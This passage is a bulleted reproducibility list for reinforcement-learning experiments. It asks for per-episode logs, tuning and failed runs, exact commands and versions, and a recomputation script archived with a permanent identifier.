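- the step count, return and clock time of every episode, labelled by run and seed;
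- the tuning runs and failed runs as well as the final ones;
- the exact command and software versions for each run, with identifiers for any reused baselines;
- a script that recomputes the paper's numbers and figures from these files, stored with them in a repository that gives the release a permanent identifier.
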